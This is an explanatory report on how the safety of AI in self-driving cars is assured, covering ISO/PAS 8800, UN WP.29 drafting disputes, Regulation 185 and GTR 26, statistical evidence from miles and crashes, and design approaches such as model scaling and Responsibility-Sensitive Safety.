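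The specification adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for weaknesses in a working system. It also adds a causal model that links root causes to errors in the AI system. Engineers use this model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce the risk.

The work runs from setting requirements to monitoring in use, and often returns to earlier stages. The example of the woman who steps out between parked vans, 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, can illustrate what each stage involves.

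**Requirements.** This step starts from the result of the whole-vehicle hazard analysis, which is done under the other standards. Suppose that analysis requires the car to stop for her. Braking takes 13.8 metres, which leaves 6.2 metres, or about 0.45 seconds at 13.9 metres per second, for everything else. If the engineers reserve 0.25 seconds for tracking, prediction, planning and the brakes, the detector has 0.2 seconds to detect her. The engineers must also choose metrics and thresholds, and define the range of inputs for which the detector must meet this limit, including how much of her is visible to the camera and in what light.

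ISO gives datasets their own lifecycle, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the usual engineering sense, verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. A dataset with all the half-hidden pedestrians its requirements call for could pass verification but fail validation because the requirements left out people on electric scooters. The safety analysis takes up about six of the chapter's sixteen pages, more than any other step.

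Engineers choose a type of model and an architecture that can limit the damage from the model's errors. For example, they might let lidar trigger braking when something solid is in the car's path, even if the camera has not recognised it as a person.

During verification and validation, the team tests the model by itself, then tests the AI system that contains it, and finally checks whether the system is safe in its intended use. The specification covers virtual and physical tests. A separate safety analysis uses the test results to look for causes. If the detector reports pedestrians late, for example, the engineers need to know whether the labels, the image resolution or a shortage of examples caused the delay, because each requires a different fix.

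The developer assembles the evidence into an "assurance argument", which supports the safety case for the whole vehicle. ISO covers how to evaluate such an argument and includes an example of its structure in an annex.

After release, the developer collects data from the field, assesses new risks and re-examines the argument at regular intervals. If the model needs retraining, the developer must plan how to validate, approve and deploy it again. These steps address drift, and also update regression, because a retrained model needs its own approval.

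Another chapter covers the software tools engineers use to build models. A bug in a program that resizes training pictures, for instance, could damage every model the company trains, even though the models' own code would not contain the mistake.

ISO sells ISO/PAS 8800, which runs to 172 pages, for 227 Swiss francs. The free preview includes the table of contents and the introduction, but none of the requirements in these chapters. Anyone who reads it can see that a dataset needs a safety analysis, but not how thorough the analysis has to be. The price is trivial for a carmaker, but it makes a company's claim to follow the document hard for the public to check, even before anyone asks to see the company's evidence.

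### One branch of a safety argument

A safety argument is structured as a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The example branch below concerns wheelchair users who come out from behind parked vehicles. Its numbers are all invented to illustrate the reasoning.

- **Top claim:** the detector reports pedestrians early enough for the car to avoid hitting them within its operational design domain.
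- **Narrower claim:** when a wheelchair user comes half into view 20 metres ahead, the detector reports the person within 0.2 seconds in at least 99.9% of encounters.
- **Reason for the threshold:** the developer expects one such encounter per million miles and will accept at most one resulting collision per billion miles, so the detector may fail in at most one encounter in a thousand.
- **Claim about the data:** the training and test sets contain enough wheelchair users, in varied light, weather and degrees of concealment, and no person or street appears in both sets.
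- **Evidence:** the dataset requirements, a count of examples by condition, an audit of the labels and the test results.

The test results carry most of the weight, so the number of test encounters matters. If the detector fails in a share p of encounters, the chance that it passes n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, the engineers need this chance to be 5% or less, which gives:

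n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.001, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the detector fails once, they need about 4,700 encounters to support the same claim. The encounters also have to be independent. A hundred video frames of one man crossing one street show the same coat, chair and light, so they count for little more than one example.

At one encounter per million miles, a developer would have to drive three billion miles to collect 3,000 natural encounters. With hired actors, dummies and simulation, a team could produce that many in months. But staged encounters come from a different distribution than those on the road. The actors may move more predictably than other people, the vans may always stand in the same car park, and simulated rain may not blur a lens as real rain does.

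The argument therefore also depends on the claim that results from staged encounters carry over to real ones. The engineers could compare the detector's reaction times in, say, 40 real encounters with those in matching staged ones. Close agreement would make the claim more believable, but it would not prove a failure rate of one in a thousand, because 40 encounters without a failure only rule out rates above about 7%.

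The developer can keep testing this branch of the argument after release by monitoring the cars. They could record each case in which lidar had tracked an object for more than 0.2 seconds before the detector classified it as a person. If the rate of such cases exceeded the limit set in the argument, the developer would have to withdraw the claim or restrict where the cars drive. This check would miss people whom both sensors failed to detect.

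A good argument makes such weak points visible, so an assessor can dispute the estimate of one encounter per million miles or ask for more real examples. An assessor given only an overall miss rate would not know what to question.

### The United Nations draft

The authorities that judge such arguments have had little guidance. In March 2025 the United Kingdom, also speaking for Germany, proposed a working group on AI at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body where countries agree on common vehicle rules. Carmakers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. Approval authorities and their technical services lacked "a frame of reference" for auditing how carmakers had developed the AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), a summary of the proposal on a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

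WP.29 had already given some general advice in a June 2024 paper. It recommended that AI software updates should not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The new group is to write a fuller reference document, separate from UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems.

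The group's draft of May 2026 lists risks by stage of development and gives examples of how to manage each one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft puts "blackbox behaviour" under model and training risks, distribution shift under data management risks, and concept drift under operational risks. An assessor using the draft as a checklist would therefore look for the three hazards at three different stages.

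Carmakers and governments had disagreed about the length of the list before this draft appeared. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April the group's catalogue had 23 risks, compared with 14 in a version from OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers. That month, the UK proposed six more risks related to how companies organise their safety work, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it.

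The dispute continued in the comments on the May draft. OICA and CLEPA wanted to remove the separate entry on systematic performance disparities, where a system consistently works worse for some groups than for others, and rely on the entry before it. Canada wanted to describe bias explicitly as such disparities. The choice could affect what manufacturers measure. A company can reasonably treat poor detection of one group as a result of poor data, but a general entry on data might lead it to report only an overall miss rate, which can hide that group's results. A separate entry would give an assessor a reason to ask for results by group.

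Canada also proposed adding regression or "catastrophic forgetting" (a model losing an ability when it learns something new) and the degradation of safety processes over time. OICA and CLEPA proposed changes to the entry on concept drift, questioned whether the extended descriptions of risks were necessary, and wanted the table of risk management practices cut down to the numbers and titles of standards. Readers would then have to buy several of those standards to find out what the practices involve.

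France defended in particular the inclusion of two risks, unreliable estimates of uncertainty and deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs. It preferred the secretariat's wording on dealing with black-box behaviour, lack of robustness, and models that fit their training data too closely or too loosely. It also wanted to remove from the annex an industry text on measures against poor robustness until the group had decided how to merge it with the main table.

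The American Automotive Policy Council (AAPC) represents the large American carmakers. It wanted a neutral, factual document that would support regulators' later decisions without anticipating them, and argued that the considerations should address risks that conventional testing doesn't capture. This last point agrees with the main argument for examining data and models. But AAPC's examples included predictive window defogging and predictive maintenance, where an error is usually much less dangerous than a missed pedestrian. AAPC presumably chose them to show that not every use of AI in a car deserves the same scrutiny.

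Germany and Japan went furthest in the other direction, with a joint proposal that comes much closer to something an assessor could enforce. They recommended requirements for risk classification, datasets, test criteria and thresholds, and continued checks throughout a vehicle's life. They wanted the strictness of safety measures to match the possible harm. They also called for a gap analysis to identify AI risks that existing standards miss.

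CITA, an international association of vehicle inspection organisations, asked that inspectors have access to software versions, event logs and the calibration status of sensors. This would help with one kind of drift, the slow misalignment of a camera. The United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's remit and bracketed other sections until it had consulted internally, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a note on the American comments.

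The group met in London on 3 and 4 June and revised the draft heavily. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the session, reports that the group limited the main use cases to driving functions and asked for another year to finish. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, the version sent to WP.29 lists seven risks that span the whole lifecycle, including poor documentation and traceability, weak organisational governance and "process drift". The UK and Canada seem to have got at least part of what they wanted on organisational risks. The published summaries don't show whether the separate entry on performance disparities was kept.

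WP.29 granted the extra year, and a formal document is due at its session in June 2027. Working documents must arrive twelve weeks earlier, so the group has to finish its text by about March. In July its chairs backed reorganising the text to separate core concepts from ways of applying them, and a late-August version moved the table of practices to an annex. In September the group considered a form on which members must give the original text, the new text and a reason for each proposed change. It scheduled meetings for 26–27 October in Tokyo, 24–25 November online and late January in Washington, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

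Undated guidance for the drafters, which refers to the August version, assigns the introduction to AAPC and the section on uses and benefits to OICA and CLEPA. Members can alter the section on risks only through change requests. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, China is one of the leads for the section on risk management, which is meant to explain how the practices would work in different certification systems without being prescriptive. Industry bodies therefore lead two of the four sections, but they would need a change request to remove a risk.

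### How much evidence is enough?

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the approach doesn't specify how much checking is enough. A developer could complete every stage in ISO/PAS 8800 without learning whether the detector is safe enough to release. In the wheelchair example, the 99.9% threshold followed from the developer's own decision to accept one collision per billion miles. If the developer had accepted ten, the same formula would have required 300 encounters instead of 3,000, and the argument would have had the same structure and the same kinds of evidence.

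For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation for hazards with the highest rating. Engineers can estimate these rates from long records of component failures. They have no comparable record for a newly trained detector in situations that nobody has yet listed.

ISO answers the objection in the specification's introduction by arguing that AI has too many uses in vehicles, with different safety requirements, and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore sets out principles that each project uses to build its own argument. It also has a section on the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, so its drafters saw some use for numbers.

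This is a good reason not to set one miss rate for every learned component, because a lane-keeping assistant on a motorway and a robotaxi outside a school need different ones. It is a weaker reason to set no rate for a single function in a defined setting, such as detecting pedestrians on city streets at up to 50 km/h. Without a set rate, two assessors could look at the same 300 successful encounters and reach opposite decisions, even if both read the specification correctly.

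Germany and Japan's proposal would partly solve this problem. If developers had to define their test criteria and thresholds before testing, they could not choose a threshold that their results already met, and an assessor could challenge a lax one early. The UN group could require this without agreeing on a figure. But its drafting guidance rules out prescriptive text, so the document due in June 2027 will probably let the developer set the threshold and the assessor decide whether it is strict enough. Sweden told WP.29 in March 2026 that it still needed to clarify, in the longer term, how approval authorities should assess the use of AI.

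## The case for judging the whole vehicle by its behaviour

A car might drive more safely than most people despite a mediocre detector, or drive badly despite well-documented training data. Many carmakers and some regulators therefore want assessors to judge the finished vehicle by how it drives, and to leave the choice of models and data largely to the developer. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) similarly told the federal government that it preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

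A pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car hits her, and a detector's miss rate affects that only through how the rest of the car responds. An assessor who studies the detector alone may worry about harmless errors and overlook dangerous combinations of errors.

### How the rest of the car absorbs errors

Suppose a camera-based detector misses 2% of half-hidden pedestrians and a lidar-based one misses 3%. If the misses are unrelated, both detectors will miss the pedestrian in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of encounters. A camera detector that looks unacceptable by itself may therefore be good enough as part of the car.

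Camera and lidar misses are usually related, because a van that hides a person from one sensor usually hides her from the other. If that happens in 1% of encounters, the combined miss rate can't fall below 1%, however good the two detectors are otherwise. Multiplying their separate miss rates therefore understates the combined rate, so engineers have to test both sensors together.

The planner can also make up for a late detection. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h hit a woman who stepped out 20 metres ahead, because its software recognised her one second late. If the planner had slowed to 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) because of the parked vans, the car would have stopped more than 6 metres short of her with the same detector and the same delay. It would have covered 8.3 metres during the lost second and about 5 metres while braking at 7 m/s².

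The Waymo school-bus fault also supports judging the whole vehicle, since testing the new predictor alone might not have exposed it. An assessor who put the car behind a stopped school bus might have seen the car drive on.

Advocates also argue that rules about a model's internals quickly become outdated. A rule on the accuracy of the object list would make sense for a modular system, but an end-to-end network may have no such list. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026) praises the new United Nations rules for being technology-neutral, since suppliers can then serve several vehicle designs. This is a good argument against rules on architecture but a weaker one against rules on training data, because both kinds of system learn from data, and too few examples of wheelchair users would be a problem for either.

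### What the United Nations rules require

On 24 June 2026, members of WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for two sets of requirements for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the two have identical content.

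The table lists the main elements, as described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the GTR proposal. UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts WP.29. The examples in the last column are illustrative and do not come from the rules.

| Element | What the manufacturer must do | Example for a woman stepping out between parked vans |
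|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited safety processes throughout the system's life | A named team reviews near misses with pedestrians and can stop a release |
| Safety case | Show with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | An argument that the car slows enough near parked vans |
| Testing | Combine virtual, track and road tests, and show that the test environments are credible | Thousands of simulated variations, a few dozen runs with a dummy, and ordinary city driving |
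| In-service monitoring and reporting | Track performance after release and report safety-relevant events | A report to the authority after a collision |
| Data recorder | Record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight | The car's speed and braking in the seconds before impact |

Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can vary the woman's speed, the light and the gap between the vans thousands of times, but it may misrepresent how she would appear on camera. Track tests use the real car and sensors, but engineers can stage only a limited number of situations. Road tests include situations nobody thought to stage, but dangerous ones are rare. A simulator is credible if its results match reality closely enough for their purpose, which engineers can check by running the same scenes on the track.

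According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. So although the requirements concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle, much of the evidence consists of documents from the manufacturer. An authority may run its own confirmatory tests, but it can hardly repeat thousands of simulations.

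Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned in its comments on the draft that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe enough. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in after cars are on the road.

Each country that applies Regulation No. 185 will have an approval authority, and mutual recognition gives that authority a lot of influence in the others. The Straits Times reports that a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. According to UNECE, Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competence of authorities also covered those that receive an approval from abroad, and the United Kingdom answered that it covered only those that grant one. If a granting authority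 lacks the skill to find a weak simulation, other countries may not catch the mistake before the cars arrive.

The industry had the opposite worry about the tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of driverless cars in the United States, supported adopting the GTR but called the draft's rules on simulation extremely prescriptive. Some covered the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance also complained that the draft did not define how much validation is enough, so a manufacturer might never know when it had finished. Critics of data and model checks make almost the same complaint about ISO/PAS 8800, so testing the whole vehicle does not avoid the problem.

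### Who is a competent and careful driver?

The rules measure an automated driving system against a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance objected that nobody can currently quantify this standard, because the draft didn't define the baseline or specify how manufacturers would show they had met it.

Suppose a woman steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds covers 10.4 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, and stops after about 24 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs almost 35 metres to stop, and hits her. If both drivers count as competent and careful, a driverless car could hit her and still match the slower driver, so whether the car passed would depend on which of the two reaction times its manufacturer chose.

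*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper on the UN's assessment methods (2025), describes one way to build a benchmark, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of how well each one drives. This would at least tie the benchmark to real driving, although the experts might disagree and few of the drives would include an emergency.

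Draft guidance for the rules, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, includes proposed wording that treats the human driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this concept. They could combine several approaches, and no single approach is presumed better. An assessor could still reject a poor explanation but would have no official figure to compare it with.

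The Alliance also objected to the draft's statement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". If the woman steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time, even with no reaction delay. One assessor might decide that she caused the crash, and another that the car should have slowed down beside the vans. The Alliance wanted a standard of unreasonable risk instead. That would remove the absolute wording, but the two assessors could still disagree about which risk was unreasonable.

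### When the rules take effect

Sources gave different dates for the regulation's entry into force. UN News expected it "in roughly one month" after the June vote, while CLEPA expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. The secretary of the working party behind the proposal gave January 2027 in The Straits Times.

The legal notice supports the January date for Regulation No. 185. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, about 30 January 2027. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the agreement's 62 parties, which is unlikely because more than half of them voted in June, all in favour.

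GTR No. 26 has no direct effect on any car. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start their own process for adopting all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that finds it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written explanation. An American robotaxi therefore won't have to meet the GTR's requirements unless the United States writes them into its own rules.

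The official guidance will probably arrive after Regulation No. 185 takes effect. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. Rules on behaviour may need updating less often than rules on neural networks, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group already wants at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals by January 2029.

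### Software updates and AI

A car's approval is based on the behaviour of a particular version of its software. If the developer then releases a new version every few weeks, the evidence behind the approval applies less and less to the software the car is running.

The draft rules dealt with this mainly through the safety management system and the safety case. Consumer Reports supported requiring both, because they oblige a manufacturer to keep its safety claims valid as it updates the software or lets the cars operate on more roads. The Alliance found the draft unclear about how a manufacturer should handle changes to the operational design domain after certification.

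In earlier advice on AI, separate from these rules, WP.29 warned against updates that significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. Such updates can be hard to recognise. An engineer might reasonably have classified Waymo's August 2025 change to prediction as an improvement to an existing function, and its effect on the cars' behaviour around school buses appeared only later. A cautious developer would rerun all its vehicle tests before every release, including tests with stopped school buses, rather than rely on a description of what had changed.

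The draft GTR also contained a statement on the use of AI. In December 2025 CLEPA and OICA, which represent European suppliers and the world's carmakers, sought to clarify it in *ADS* (2025). Technology-neutral rules don't prevent an assessor from asking about training data, since a safety case can include such evidence, but they leave the manufacturer freer to argue that its road tests make that evidence unnecessary. The UN's separate group on AI is working on advice for assessors about this.

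### Other standards and European law

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars, can help a manufacturer build its safety case. It lists the topics that the case should address, so it works well as a checklist for finding omissions. It lets the developer choose the design and sets no pass mark for driving.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems. In the draft's contents list, the definition of "risk acceptance criteria" comes before that of safety requirements, so a team that follows this order sets its threshold before it has any test results.

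The European Union already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They cover the manufacturer's safety management system, the traffic scenarios relevant to the vehicle, the results of virtual tests and the data that manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use. Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules.

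### How many miles are enough?

If the aim is fewer deaths, the most direct test is to let the cars drive and count the deaths. But fatal crashes are rare compared with the distance people drive.

The calculation for the wheelchair encounters works for miles too. After N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on r, the rate of deaths per mile, is:

r ≈ 3/N

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) without a death, or about 435 million miles with one death. Waymo's 200 million miles would fall short even if they had included no deaths, because the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles.

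Safe fleets would also often fail this test. A fleet with half the true death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. Failing the test would therefore leave it unclear whether a fleet was dangerous.

These calculations treat all the miles as if one driver had driven them, but a fleet goes through many software versions while it builds up its record. If ten versions shared 275 million miles equally, each would have 27.5 million, and the upper bound for each version would be about 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

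A developer who argues that older miles make the current car look worse than it is might be assuming that each version is better than the last. That assumption is often plausible, but the miles were meant to provide the evidence for it. The school-bus fault appeared in a fleet with a long record, and the miles driven before August 2025 contained no warning of it.

### Comparing like with like

The choice of roads can distort the comparison as well. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles on quiet streets and six in busy centres, and drive half their miles in each. Their average is four. Now suppose a robotaxi fleet has the same crash rates in both places but drives 90% of its miles on quiet streets. Its average would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, so it would look 40% safer than human drivers even though it is no safer on either kind of street.

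Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in 2026 created the same difficulty, because it abruptly changed the mix of roads behind the company's crash rate. A benchmark that still included freeway driving would no longer be a like-for-like comparison, and the cars' earlier freeway record would be less relevant to their current driving.

In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), which builds on expert discussions held in 2023, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warns that simple comparisons between automated and human-driven vehicles raise practical problems for certification. It wants regulators to supplement them with like-for-like comparisons and to examine how risks shift between groups of people. A fleet that prevented 100 serious crashes between cars but caused five new ones with wheelchair users would reduce the total by 95 while leaving wheelchair users worse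 off.

Researchers also need to know how far the cars have driven. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but Consumer Reports points out that a crash count means little without the miles travelled. It wants reports to include those miles and to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain and whether remote staff were involved. ITF likewise recommends that authorities require companies to report incidents, total distances driven and the environments in which the cars drove. If the authorities published those figures, outside researchers could account for cars being driven on quiet streets without relying on the company's own analysis.

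### Using crashes that are more common than deaths

Researchers can judge a fleet's safety before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles if they count severe crashes in which nobody died. Suppose that human drivers have 20 crashes with serious injuries per 100 million miles and that a fleet has eight over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of eight is about 3.5 to 15.8, so the researchers could conclude that the fleet had reduced such crashes by between 21% and 83%. Human drivers would be involved in about one death over that distance, so researchers could learn very little from a fleet's count of zero or one.

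This is a strong reply to the 275-million-mile problem. Serious-injury and fatal crashes share many causes, such as high speed and late braking, so a large fall in one makes a fall in the other likely. Researchers employed by Waymo report, in peer-reviewed comparisons of this kind, that its vehicles have fewer injury crashes per mile than their human benchmarks. Peer review lets outsiders criticise the method, but it doesn't replace an independent analysis, because the company's staff still choose the benchmark and decide which human crashes count as comparable.

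The substitute works less well for rare kinds of crash. A fleet may avoid most collisions at city junctions and still have a fault that makes it enter closed freeway lanes at high speed. The junctions would dominate its injury statistics for years, even if the freeway fault was more likely to kill someone. The substitute also doesn't fully solve the problem of software versions. If ten versions shared the 100 million miles in the example equally, each would cover 10 million miles, and human drivers would have only two serious-injury crashes over that distance.

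Developers can get more data by counting minor injuries or airbag deployments, but the more common the event, the weaker its link to deaths. Minor crashes are also harder to compare with those of human drivers, who may not report a dented bumper. The Alliance raised a related objection to the reporting thresholds in the UN draft. It complained that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car might need towing merely because a minor knock had broken a sensor.

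Some dangerous faults cause no crashes for a while. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions linked to its school-bus fault, so its crash rate would not have revealed the problem. Advocates of judging behaviour can rightly answer that illegal passes are behaviour too and that a developer should monitor them, but somebody has to decide in advance which behaviour to count. ITF recommends that authorities consider near misses as well as crashes. The data recorder could help, although CLEPA warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicles.

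Staged tests can expose a weakness before it hurts anyone, and the assessor does not need to look inside the model. An authority could place dummies representing wheelchair users, scooter riders and half-hidden pedestrians in the car's path and see whether it brakes. In a Consumer Reports survey from December 2024, 59% of American adults strongly supported, and another 20% somewhat supported, a "vision test" to check whether driverless cars detect and respond to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human would.

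Such a test has to change often. ITF warns that manufacturers may tune their cars to known scenarios, and it recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios. If every car faces the same dummy beside the same white van, developers will soon have cars that brake reliably for that dummy. A good result would then have the same weakness as one on an unrepresentative test set. ITF does not treat behavioural tests as sufficient, and it also recommends that authorities be able to verify how developers collect and handle training data, and that AI systems be able to explain their decisions.

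## The cases for changing the design of the system

Assessors who inspect training data and those who test finished cars both accept the system's design as given. Other engineers want to change the design but disagree about how. Some want larger learned models with fewer hand-made parts, trained on more varied data so that fewer situations are unfamiliar. Others expect learned models to keep making mistakes that nobody can explain, and want to add explicit rules and independent checks around them. Waymo uses some of both approaches.

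### Larger models and more varied data

Pretraining is one way to address the shortage of rare situations in driving data. Engineers first train a model on a huge collection of images and text, mostly unrelated to driving, and then continue its training on driving data. The model may then recognise a wheelchair from its training on captioned photographs, even if the fleet has recorded very few. But photographs don't show how quickly a wheelchair can roll off a dropped kerb, so the model still has to learn that from driving data.

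Developers can also use fleet logs to train prediction models without paying people to label the right answers. In a recording of a junction, for example, the next few seconds show where everybody went. Developers can therefore train on far more driving than they could pay people to label.

Advocates also want to remove the hand-made interfaces between modules, so that the predictor can use details that a box and a label leave out, such as a pedestrian looking at her phone. Waymo says it used to have specialised modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and tracking cars. It now prefers fewer, larger models, which let the data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". Uber's assumption that pedestrians cross only near crosswalks was one such prior.

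The largest models are too big to run on a car's computer. Waymo therefore trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce its behaviour and run in the car. Waymo says the student keeps the teacher's superior performance, but gives no figures for rare situations, where a loss of performance would matter most.

### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested how much larger models and more training data help. They trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each model received five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

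The prediction loss fell as the researchers spent more computation, C, on training. This curve fitted the results well:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. L∞ is a constant that extra computation doesn't reduce. Suppose the loss is 10, of which 4 is the constant, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the rest. The loss would fall to 7 after the first increase and 5.5 after the second, but never below 4.

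Part of that constant may be real unpredictability, since nobody can know whether a driver will turn without indicating. But the researchers suspect that their limited dataset, the overlap between training examples and the information lost between perception and prediction also contribute. Their models received positions, headings, speeds and box sizes, plus the road layout and traffic lights, but no camera images. So the study supports larger prediction models, but it didn't test end-to-end driving or whether the information lost before prediction adds to the constant.

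For every tenfold increase in computation, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and learned from about 2.8 times as many examples. It was also roughly 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation. The researchers explain this by saying that most driving consists of things like going straight, so driving models need comparatively more data to capture uncommon behaviour.

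Several earlier studies had found that good predictions often failed to produce good driving. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also had their models drive in 30-second simulations, in which some of the other road users could react. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve as computation increased. This result is valuable because the researchers changed little except the scale of the models, whereas earlier studies had compared models that differed in many ways.

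A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or went much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures could therefore fall because fewer cars fell far short of the human driver's distance, even if a rare kind of collision stayed as common as before. The researchers also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a law for driving performance.

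Baniodeh and colleagues summarise similar work elsewhere. In 2024, Zheng and others trained end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving, and found that performance improved steadily with more data and that adding rare scenarios brought large gains. That suggests developers should choose their data carefully as well as collect more of it. Yao and others reported in 2025 that their largest models fitted the training data too closely, and warned against scaling beyond a certain point. Wayve's 2023 study used 4,700 hours of driving and found that larger models generated better video of traffic, but this does not show that they drive better.

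### Models that drive from camera images

Waymo's 2025 challenge for end-to-end driving from camera images offers more direct evidence about pretraining. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) describe the winning entry in *Poutine*. It is a three-billion-parameter vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text). They trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of rare situations, then adjusted it using fewer than 500 video frames labelled with human preferences. Even before that adjustment, its driving on the validation set scored almost as well with human raters as that of Waymo's expert.

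Ninety-four hours is very little driving data, so much of the model's performance probably comes from its earlier training on images and text. But the score measures how people rate the model's chosen path, not how often a car driven by the model would hit something over a million miles.

Waymo has also built a research model, EMMA, that turns camera video and a written route into a series of future positions for the car, according to AI Engineer's *Waymo's EMMA*, a summary of a talk by one of its researchers. The chip company NVIDIA aims its Alpamayo model at rare situations too, as the full title of *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) indicates. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning in words before generating a path. This takes time, and in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), generating the path remains a bottleneck even after the reasoning step is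 improved.

Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning, so it uses its own only for slower analysis of unusual scenes, such as a police officer giving hand signals after a collision.

The companies' own claims are harder to assess. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say that their end-to-end systems are capable of humanlike reasoning, Axios reports. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's engineers may well be right, but neither Thirumalai nor Waymo's own post on the subject gave failure rates, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo is urging on the industry favour Waymo, which has by far the longest driverless record.

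### A rule for keeping a safe distance

The best-known proposal for constraining learned parts with explicit rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, with the planning software unchanged throughout. But a mathematical rule needs to be proved only once, and the proof still holds after every update to the learned model.

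For one car following another, the rule sets this minimum distance (or zero, if the result is negative):

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking assumed for the front car.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

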